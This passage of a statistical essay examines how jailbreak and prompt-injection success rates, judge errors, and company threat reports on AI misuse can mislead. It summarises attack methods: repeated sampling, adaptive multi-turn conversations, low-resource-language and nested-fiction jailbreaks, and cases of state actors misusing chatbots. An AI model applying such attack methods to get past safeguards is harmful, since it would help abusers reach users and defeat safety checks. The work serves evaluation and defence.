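A K of 5 or 10 attempts better describes someone who rewords a request by hand a few times before giving up. It also fits a service that suspends accounts after a few flagged requests, though an attacker with many accounts can make that many attempts with each.

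For automated attacks, K should be in the hundreds or more. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can cut them off, so only the cost of computing limits K. With K that large, safety depends on the share of requests with any appreciable chance of success, and B is much safer.

Best-of-K scoring also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who wants an abusive message will recognise one. A novice who wants technical instructions may be unable to pick the one correct answer out of 50, in which case the best-of-50 rate overstates the danger. Chouldechova and colleagues found that having a separate scoring model, rather than the final judge, choose the response lowered the ASR only modestly. But that scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, so it does not represent a novice well.

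### What recent system cards report

Some companies now publish several values of K. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives prompt-injection results from a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

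The order is the same in every column. If all attacks had been equally likely to work, 15 attempts would have raised Opus 5's 0.4% to about 5.8% and Fable 5's 0.6% to about 8.6%. The lower figures in the table suggest that successes were concentrated in some scenarios.

Fable 5.1's row is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07% with an exact interval of 0.02% to 0.16%, so its lead over Opus 5 looks real if the runs are close to independent. Anthropic's filters sometimes pass a request to an older model, and the card concludes that this doesn't make attacks any easier, because attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 such runs, compared with four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The evidence for this is weaker, since with a single success the older model's rate could be anything from almost zero to 0.34%. The two groups also contain different mixes of tasks. About half of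 the coding runs went to the older model, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others, and attacks on coding tasks rarely worked (0.3% after 15 attempts, against 4.1% for tasks in a graphical interface). A fair comparison would stay within one type of task.

The benchmark changed over the summer. In July, The Decoder reported rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Both had more than doubled by September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reports. On the same test, Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's, but comparing it with Opus 5's July figure would show a drop of only half.

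Comparisons with other developers are even less reliable. The best rival model in the card had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic believes the testers reached those models through public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. The card does exclude models that human red teamers attacked during the collection of the benchmark's attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others.

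The measured success rate can rise sharply as K increases. VentureBeat describes the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of cases had at least one success within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate without safeguards would have reached 98% after about 20 attempts, but roughly a fifth of cases had no success in all 200. A beta-binomial model can describe this kind of variation. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

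The September card gives results at several values of K for only some of its tests. In a test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 requests ten times each and reported that the model refused 90.3% of the time. That is a share of the 610 attempts, so the model failed to refuse about 59 times. Those failures could come from as few as six requests or as many as 59, so the best-of-10 rate could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. OpenAI likewise gives only one refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra on its tests of forbidden cyber requests, 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 91.5% is a one-shot rate, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts, averaged across requests, could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%.

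### Single prompts and whole conversations

Real attackers also change their requests after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, first with 2,006 single prompts each and then in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 but fell from 34.05% to 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, reversing the two models' ranking.

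Sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. The single-prompt rates have margins of about 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points. In the conversation data, the roughly 466 attacks per model came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within a conversation are probably related. Even if each conversation counted as a single trial, the 16.8-point gap between the two models would have a margin of about 10 points.

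Extra attempts can't explain the fall in Nova 2 Lite's rate, because a best-of-K rate on the same requests is never below the one-shot rate. The two tests must use different requests or count different things. One difference is that Conley and Chang divide by the number of attacks, which averaged about 4.8 per conversation. If one attack in a five-attack conversation succeeds, their method gives 20%, while best-of-5 scoring would give 100%.

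Models with similar results in the single-prompt test can differ widely in conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.19%, and GPT-5.4 were only 11 successes apart on single prompts, a gap that independent samples of this size would show by chance about a quarter of the time. In conversation, Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 11.16%, less than half of GPT-5.4's. Settings also affect ASR in conversation, which fell from 88.30% to 43.47% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was switched on.

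### How a judge's errors change the rate

Everything so far takes the judge's verdicts as correct. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also marks as successes. A fraction TPR × a of all responses are then correctly marked successes, and a fraction FPR × (1 − a) are wrongly marked ones:

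expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two equally safe systems each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Solving the formula gives the judge a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. With 1,000 requests per system, a 14-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

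Judges' errors can depend on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. Other researchers have found that attack success rates fall as responses get longer, and that model judges favour their own output. Errors can also depend on the attack, because attacks that append gibberish to a request may produce rambling replies that a judge misclassifies as compliance.

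False positives matter most for safe systems. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a system that is never successfully attacked has an expected measured attack success rate of 5%, and a system with a true rate of 1% has an expected measured rate of 5.85%. Most of the recorded successes in the second case are false positives.

Best-of-K scoring gives the judge K chances to make one of these mistakes, so a judge that is accurate on single responses can still be unreliable for best-of-K. If it wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, independently each time, it will pass at least one of 50 responses for 39% of requests, even if no response was harmful.

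### The correction and its price

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both equal 0.5, so the false difference disappears.

In practice someone has to estimate TPR and FPR by labelling a sample of responses by hand, and the errors in those estimates carry over. To a good approximation, the standard error of the corrected rate is

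√(SE(ASR)² + a² × SE(TPR)² + (1 − a)² × SE(FPR)²)/(TPR − FPR)

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 requests on the first system and estimates the judge's two rates from 50 real successes and 50 real failures. The raw ASR of 46% has a margin of about 3 points, while the corrected rate of 50% has a margin of 14. Labelling ten times as many responses would reduce the corrected rate's margin to about 7 points. Even if the judge's rates were known exactly, the margin would be 5 points, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the sampling error. The correction removes the bias in the raw ASR, but with only 100 labelled responses it leaves a margin too wide to separate most systems.

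For a very safe system, a small set of labels may not be enough to show whether the corrected ASR is above zero. Suppose the observed ASR is 8%, the TPR is 90%, and the judge wrongly counted 5 of 100 failed attacks as successes. The Wilson interval for the judge's FPR runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The corrected ASR is 6.6% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end, where an analyst would report zero.

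The labels also have to come from each system in the comparison, because the judge's error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each system and, where needed, for each attack. Under best-of-K scoring, the relevant errors are those in the final verdict on each request.

### Two judges, the same responses

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much results depend on the choice of judge in Garak, a popular open-source tool that tests models automatically. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories. Garak's built-in judges, most of which look for fixed text patterns, and a language model, Grok 4.1, each scored every response. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses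 in six.

A judge's errors on individual responses don't always change the ASR, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. But the ASR can't be off by more than the judge's total error rate, which gives a margin when the true and false positive rates are unknown. Erez and colleagues use such margins and find that some reported scores could be off by as much as 33 points in either direction. Running more prompts would not narrow these margins.

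To find out which judge was right, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 agreed 89% of the time. In one category, the built-in judge agreed with the reference only 2% of the time. However, the built-in judges did better than Grok 4.1 in four categories.

The reference, GPT-5.2, also makes errors. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and disagreed with it on 14: ten false positives and four false negatives. That puts its error rate between about 4% and 11%, which is small compared with the gap between 72% and 89%. But 200 labels is only about eight per category, far too few to correct the ASR for any single category.

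### From first place to last

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows both problems in one set of experiments. The researchers tried eight attack methods on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3), using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model uses written criteria to judge whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

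For attacks that use less widely spoken languages, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). This method ranks first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the Qwen3 judge. Of 50 Vicuna responses the researchers read, 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

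The fall to last place is not a small-sample effect, since the next-lowest method had 23 successes under the same judge. First place under keyword matching is less certain, because the runner-up had 137 successes to the leader's 144.

The Qwen3 judge is not the strictest for every method. For one based on nested fiction, it found 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier found none. The judges may be applying different definitions of success, making different mistakes, or both, and nobody can tell which without independent labels.

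The other reversal comes from the number of attempts. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fiction method by 64% to 32%. The rewriting method had five separate searches and up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction method had one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five responses and cut the rewriting method to a single search, the fiction method led by 66% to 16%. Because the response limit and the number of searches changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

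Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that these results are statistically significant. They ran each full experiment once and did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. Still, with 50 requests, sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. Treating the methods' results as independent gives an interval of about 12 to 48 points for the first lead and 31 to 64 for the second. These intervals do not account for a fault in the judge or for all the variation that repeated runs might reveal.

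In a final experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each, at a common default temperature. No request had succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. The 50% figure may be inflated, because a judge that wrongly counted only 0.7% of responses as successes would produce it even if no attempt had succeeded. One author read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. This estimate is subjective, but it suggests that most of the 50% was real, and that a model's refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence that it will keep refusing when the request is repeated.

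### Fifty prompts and DeepSeek R1

At the end of January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a comparison of R1 with other models. They drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and ran an automatic attack algorithm on each. The attacks succeeded against R1 on all 50 prompts. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' conclusion that this "contrasts starkly with other leading models", and SecurityWeek noted that no other model in the test had a 100% attack success rate.

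The rates for other models below come from TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. TechRadar attributes the 86% rate to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist, and appears to mean GPT-4o. The intervals are Wilson score intervals.

| Model | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval |
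|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

Because R1 blocked no prompts, it did worse on every prompt that another model blocked, so a paired test is possible without the results for each prompt. Llama blocked two. Two tosses of a fair coin land the same way half the time, so this gap is no evidence of a difference. GPT-4o blocked seven, and seven tosses all land the same way 1.6% of the time. This is suggestive but misses the 1% threshold under a Bonferroni correction for comparing R1 with the five other models in the test. The two safest models blocked 32 and 37 prompts, and their gaps with R1 are far too large to be due to chance.

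The order of Claude and o1-preview is also unresolved. Attacks succeeded on 18 prompts against Claude and 13 against o1-preview. Even if those 13 were all among Claude's 18, which would be the strongest evidence of a difference, the p-value would be 6.3%. The same holds for Llama and GPT-4o, which are also five successes apart. The 50 prompts therefore support dividing the models into two groups, with R1, Llama and GPT-4o in one and Claude and o1-preview in the other, but they don't support singling out R1.

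Cisco's results give little support to its suggestion that R1's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised the model's safety. Llama, which Cisco did not class as a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. The other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest ASR.

The researchers set the temperature to zero, which they called the most conservative setting. This makes results easier to reproduce but removes most of the variation between responses to the same prompt. A persistent attacker who samples repeatedly relies on that variation, so the low rates for Claude and o1-preview may understate how often such an attacker could succeed at an ordinary temperature.

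## Misuse reports by country and threat actor: which cases get counted

Unlike red-team tests, where the number of attacks is known, AI companies' threat reports cover only the misuse that investigators found and the company chose to publish. A count of those cases by country therefore depends on who was caught and whose case was published, as well as on who misuses AI.

### What counts as one case

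OpenAI publishes case studies, usually about a cluster of accounts. Each adds one to a count of cases, although the operations behind them differ enormously in size. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) began with a single ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit status reports on an effort to silence the government's critics. The effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Another case was a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

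Google counts groups, divided into government-backed hackers and "information operations" (covert propaganda), and compares how heavily they use its chatbot, Gemini. Microsoft also writes about named hacking groups, such as Forest Blizzard (called APT28 by others). Anthropic discloses how many accounts it bans, but one criminal can open dozens.

Google has also widened its search. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covered groups it already knew about and mostly examined their use of Gemini. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's business that investigates break-ins, and the November edition (2026) includes misuse of other companies' tools. If Google reported more cases in 2026 than in 2025, the wider search could explain some of the increase.

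One case in the May edition probably didn't involve Gemini. Criminals had planned a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because their script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Criminals who removed such signs from their script might never have been counted.

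### How investigators assign a country

OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so people there reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which make their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Investigators have to rely on other clues to the users' location. In one operation that OpenAI described in June 2025, the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours. The hours alone would be weak evidence, because Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone. In a case from February 2026, the users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of the mainland, not the traditional ones used in Hong Kong.

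Such clues can make an attribution likely without establishing who gave the orders. One user in the June 2025 report claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for or against the claim. In another case, people used false identities to apply for remote technology jobs. OpenAI could not determine their locations or nationalities, but their behaviour matched schemes that others had connected to North Korea. Some of them may have been contractors, including people in the United States.

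A country label can also refer to where an operation is based or to who runs it. OpenAI places the romance scam in Cambodia, where the scammers very likely worked. But it also notes public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations there, and the scammers used ChatGPT to translate for Chinese-speaking supervisors, so one analyst could count the case under Cambodia and another under China. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports on a case that Google identified only by language. Adding it to Russia's total would be a guess, since people speak Russian in many countries.

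### Four cases out of ten

According to OpenAI's June 2025 report, four of its ten cases (40%) likely originated in China. If those cases were a random sample of misuse, the exact 95% confidence interval for China's share would be about 12% to 74%, but OpenAI chose them for publication.

China's share also depends on how OpenAI divides its cases. One of the ten covers two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. Splitting it would give China five of eleven cases, or 45%.

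In later reports, the choice of topic strongly affected China's share. OpenAI's June 2026 report was about foreign interference in American debates over AI, and both of its clusters were likely Chinese. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered a single Russian cluster. China's share was 40% in the first report, 100% in the second and zero in the third. The rise between the two June reports need not mean that Chinese misuse surged, because two cases drawn at random from their combined twelve would both be Chinese 23% of the time.

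Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, but its January 2025 report profiles groups from only four: Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. Google named the same four in its February 2026 report. Readers can't tell whether groups from the other countries all used Gemini less, or by how much.

### How detection can reverse the order

Suppose threat actor A runs 40 operations on a company's chatbot in a year and threat actor B runs 15. The company detects 10% of A's operations and 40% of B's, and publishes all it detects. Its report will list four cases for A and six for B, so B will look 50% more active than A, even though A ran more than two and a half times as many operations.

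The order reverses whenever the ratio of the detection rates is larger than the ratio of the true numbers. Here B's operations are four times as likely to be detected as A's, but A runs only 2.7 times as many as B. Outsiders can't correct the counts because they don't know the detection rates, and the company may not know them either.

Four and six are averages, so the counts in any one year would vary. If detections are independent, B has more published cases than A 72% of the time, the two tie 11% of the time, and A correctly comes first only 17% of the time. If A and B each had ten times as many operations, B would come first about 99% of the time.

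Detection rates probably differ between real threat actors. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model, so it should be able to spot an operation that uses ChatGPT for everything more easily than one that occasionally asks it for a translation. OpenAI made a related point about the fake job applicants, whose use of AI throughout their work gave investigators more to see. The published cases therefore likely over-represent clumsy or heavy users.

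Technology can change the detection rate too. According to Otto, Google found that the automated hacking tools in its November report are fast but leave conspicuous traces. If hackers in one country adopt such tools first, investigators may find more of their operations even if the number of operations stays the same. Other actors are becoming harder to follow. Google's May report describes services that provide anonymous access to AI models and automatically replace accounts.

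Some operations never use an American company's model. The Chinese effort described in February 2026 also used AI models that its staff ran locally, especially Chinese ones. ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. If the user had done all the planning on a local model, OpenAI would have had no case to report.

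### Iran or China on Gemini

Google's January 2025 report gives the number of groups and some information on volume of use, so readers can test directly how much the choice of unit matters. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

| Country | Hacking groups | Propaganda groups | Volume of Gemini use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | 8 | highest in both categories |
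| China | over 20 | 3 | second highest for hacking |
| North Korea | 9 | none listed | not given |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | "limited" for hacking |

Iran's hackers used Gemini the most, but China had the most hacking groups using it. If "over 10" Iranian groups means 11 and "over 20" Chinese groups means 21, the average Iranian group used Gemini at least 1.9 times as much as the average Chinese one. Both rankings are correct, but the number of groups is more useful for judging how widely a country's hackers have adopted Gemini, while the volume of use is more useful for planning the review of their prompts.

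Iran's lead by volume may depend on a single group. APT42, which specialises in deceptive emails, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. Without it, Iran would have less than 70% of its original volume, and China would rank first if its volume was higher than that. Google didn't publish the volumes, so nobody outside the company can check.

Among propaganda groups, Iran leads in both number of groups and number of prompts, but its lead is larger in prompts. It had eight of the 15 groups from the three countries listed, or 53%, and sent three quarters of all prompts from propaganda groups. Russia had more groups than China, but Google doesn't say which of the two sent more prompts. One network, DRAGONBRIDGE, accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese activity.

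Volume is also a poor measure of harm. Google judged that most of the Russian hackers' limited use was benign. It also saw threat actors rephrase or resend refused prompts, so a user who fails four times adds more to the volume than one who succeeds on the first try. Automation can inflate prompt counts further. In May 2026 Google described one group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws. APT45 could outweigh dozens of other groups in a count of prompts, though it adds only one to a count of groups.

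All these figures cover only groups Google already knew about. A country whose hackers Google hadn't identified would have a count of zero, however much they used Gemini. Google offers several possible reasons for the low Russian numbers. The hackers may have avoided Western platforms for fear of monitoring, used Russian tools, run models on their own computers, or preferred another Western company's chatbot. Only the first three would make Russia's use of American AI low overall.

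### Three possible denominators

Dividing misuse cases by total users doesn't make China comparable with other countries, because ChatGPT officially has no users there. People in China who connect through VPNs appear to be in the VPN server's country, so they inflate that country's denominator. Automatically created accounts also inflate user counts.

Dividing state operations by user numbers would mislead even if the user numbers were accurate, because government hackers are not a random sample of the public. Suppose two countries each run five operations, and one has 50 million ordinary users while the other has 1 million. The rates are 0.1 and 5 operations per million users. This fiftyfold difference comes from how many ordinary people use the chatbot, not from how aggressive either government is. The number of users is a better denominator for common crimes such as petty fraud, which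 ordinary account holders might commit.

Dividing by the number of known groups gives only the share of a country's known hacking groups that use a given AI product. If Google were tracking 100 Chinese groups and 12 Iranian ones, for example, 21 Chinese and 11 Iranian groups using Gemini would mean adoption rates of 21% and 92%. Google's report doesn't give these totals, and they would be imperfect because investigators decide when to split one group into two and may know one country's hackers better than another's. Someone merging lists from different companies could also easily count a group twice if it has two names, like the Chinese network that OpenAI's June 2026 report calls "Spamouflage/DRAGONBRIDGE".

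The third candidate is all operations anyone has seen on any platform, with or without AI. This would show what share of a country's known propaganda or hacking involves AI, which is closer to what most readers want to know. Companies would have to pool their cases and remove duplicates. Operations that nobody noticed would still be missing, and AI use might make an operation easier or harder to notice.

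### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

A denominator can also be wrong when an analyst labels a few groups and then counts everything those groups do. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Two of the four were researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells security products.

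The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. The researchers classified eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI played any part in it.

The denominator is also flawed, because it appears to exclude every ransomware group except the ten listed in a table later in the paper. Those ten groups' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Without two of them, Play and Medusa, the sum is exactly 2,272. But the table's heading describes all ten as associated with AI, which would make the share 100%.

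With thousands of attacks in the data, a Wilson interval would run from 79.3% to 82.2% and suggest great precision. The result really rests on ten yes-or-no decisions, and a few of them can move it almost anywhere:

| Groups classified as AI users | Attacks in 2024 | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in the table | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight behind the published figure | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| Those eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
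| Those eight without the four classified from CISA advisories | 565 | 20.1% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

The fourth row matters because the paper cited CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for four groups that together accounted for 1,707 of the attacks. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the cited CISA advisories mention AI. For Akira, which accounted for another 314 attacks, the evidence was a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". The paper used this forecast to classify attacks from 2024. Of the eight groups, only FunkSec has a cited source whose title calls its ransomware AI-powered.

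The paper also describes a "surge" in AI-driven ransomware that its data don't support. Applying the same eight labels to the 2023 column gives 2,262 of 2,751 attacks, or 82.2%, so the share would have fallen slightly by 2024.

*When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) reported that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. The exaggeration was already in the paper it covered, whose subtitle called 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-Driven". The following month, security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that critics noticed that the paper's examples included malware that had been inactive for years. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered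 attacks.

MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October 2025. TechRadar reports that a note in its place said the paper was being updated after recent reviews. Techzine reports that MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The withdrawal doesn't show that ransomware groups avoid AI, and Google's 2026 reports contain good evidence that other criminals use it. To estimate the share of attacks involving AI, researchers would have to draw a random sample of attacks from all groups and check each for signs of AI. Many attacks would leave no clear signs, so the estimate might be a wide range with a large "unknown" category.

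### A defence of case reports

AI companies can reasonably reply that their threat reports were never meant as statistics. OpenAI says its June 2026 report is meant to help industry, governments and the public identify and disrupt foreign manipulation. A single well-documented case can do that without a denominator. Someone who learns how the Cambodian scammers moved their targets from an advertisement to a chatbot and then to a human "mentor" can recognise a similar scam, however common such scams are. Google worked with the maker of the software the criminals had planned to attack, and believes this may have prevented the attack.

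The companies also state some limits of their reports. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that the scams it disrupted were difficult to compare because its evidence was fragmentary. It relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not verify the number of victims or the money taken. OpenAI also rates influence campaigns by how far they spread. It placed the two Chinese propaganda campaigns in its June 2026 report in the lowest of six categories, so counting them as successes would misread the report.

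This defence works better for the individual cases than for the comparisons between them. OpenAI said that "a significant number" of operations appeared to come from China, then gave the figure as four in ten, and Google called Iranian groups the heaviest users of Gemini. Both statements accurately describe the cases the companies had. But placed in an executive summary without the method of selection, they make it easy for readers to draw conclusions about countries, and adding a sentence of explanation would have taken little effort.

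### What would make countries comparable

Publishers would have to give the number of operations they disrupted in the period, including those they didn't write up, and explain how they chose which ones to publish. They would also need to define an operation and give the numbers of accounts, groups and prompts for each country, so readers could see whether the ranking depends on which unit is counted. Cases of uncertain origin should have a separate category.

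Knowing how each investigation began would help analysts compare countries. A tip from another company, a search for a known group and an automatic alert differ in how likely they are to uncover a given operation. If most Chinese cases came from searches for known groups and most Iranian cases from automatic alerts, comparing the totals would be unfair, but analysts could still compare the cases that came from alerts.

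The detection rate is the hardest number to supply. A company could estimate it by having testers run simulated operations on its service without warning the investigators. If the investigators caught 5 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 47%. Six real cases would then imply about 24 operations, with a range of 13 to 54 that reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate. The simulations would have to imitate each country's operators separately, because applying a single detection rate to every country would leave the published ranking unchanged.

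Two companies could also estimate a country's total number of operations by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one company found 12 operations, the other found 10, and four were on both lists, the estimate would be 12 × 10/4, or 30. This assumes that the companies search independently and that every operation is equally likely to be found. But OpenAI shares its findings with other companies. If two of the four matches came from such tips, the second company would have found only eight operations by itself, two of which were also on the first company's list, and the estimate would rise to 48. Neither estimate would include operations that ran entirely on local models.

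Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold detection rates by country, since hackers could use them to learn where they are least likely to be detected. Companies could release these rates after a delay or give them to an independent analyst. Publishing the total number of disrupted operations and the rule for choosing cases would help attackers much less, and would be enough to prevent some of the worst misreadings.

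## Report totals by company: the Amazon child-abuse reports

AI companies choose which threat reports to publish, but American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. Even so, totals of these mandatory reports can mislead when used to compare companies. In 2025, Amazon had by far the highest total in what many readers took to be a count of AI-generated abuse images, but Amazon says none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image.

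### One checkbox with several meanings

The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that passes them to the police. Its reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In *Lost and Exploited*, testimony to the US Senate, NCMEC vice president Shehan (2026) points out that companies don't have to search for abuse material or give substantive details when they report it. A company that never scans its files can therefore obey the law and report very little.

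The reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, a tick means the file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But Stanford researchers learned in interviews that companies used the box more loosely, as Pfefferkorn describes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A tick could mean a newly generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or a user's attempt to upload a known abuse image to an AI tool. It could also mean that a company had found old abuse images in the data it was collecting to train a model. Companies could explain which they meant in a free-text field, but the field is optional and many reports are automated.

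### 485,000 reports

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Of the 2025 reports, Amazon sent 380,000 (78%), OpenAI sent 75,000 (15%), and everyone else sent about 30,000.

The New York Times published the new total in July 2025. Its story, which also ran as The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), opened with a "new flood" of material created by AI. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* described the total as "485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). A day after publishing its story, the Times corrected it to say that the reports also covered attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that NCMEC called the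 numbers a "wake-up call" in a blog post. The post gave no breakdown. The press release for a Senate bill later cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

Anyone who read the figures this way would have concluded that Amazon's AI products were producing five times as much abuse material as OpenAI's.

### What Amazon had found

Bloomberg published a different explanation on 29 January 2026, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*. Amazon had been scanning data, mostly from the public web, before using it to train AI models. It compared each file's *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images of real children, then removed and reported the matches. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material and that the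 company knew of no case of its models producing any.

Many of the matches were also wrong. A hash scanner can accept near matches, which helps it catch cropped or resized copies but also produces false matches. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold". In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported the results of a human review. Of 1,098,047 reports from the training-data scans in 2025, 4,376 concerned confirmed abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. If the error rate was the same all year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports behind the July headlines concerned real abuse material.

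Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rarer still, as when an AI judge tests a very safe model. Amazon says on its website that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than one file in 1,800, while confirmed abuse images made up no more than about one in 450,000.

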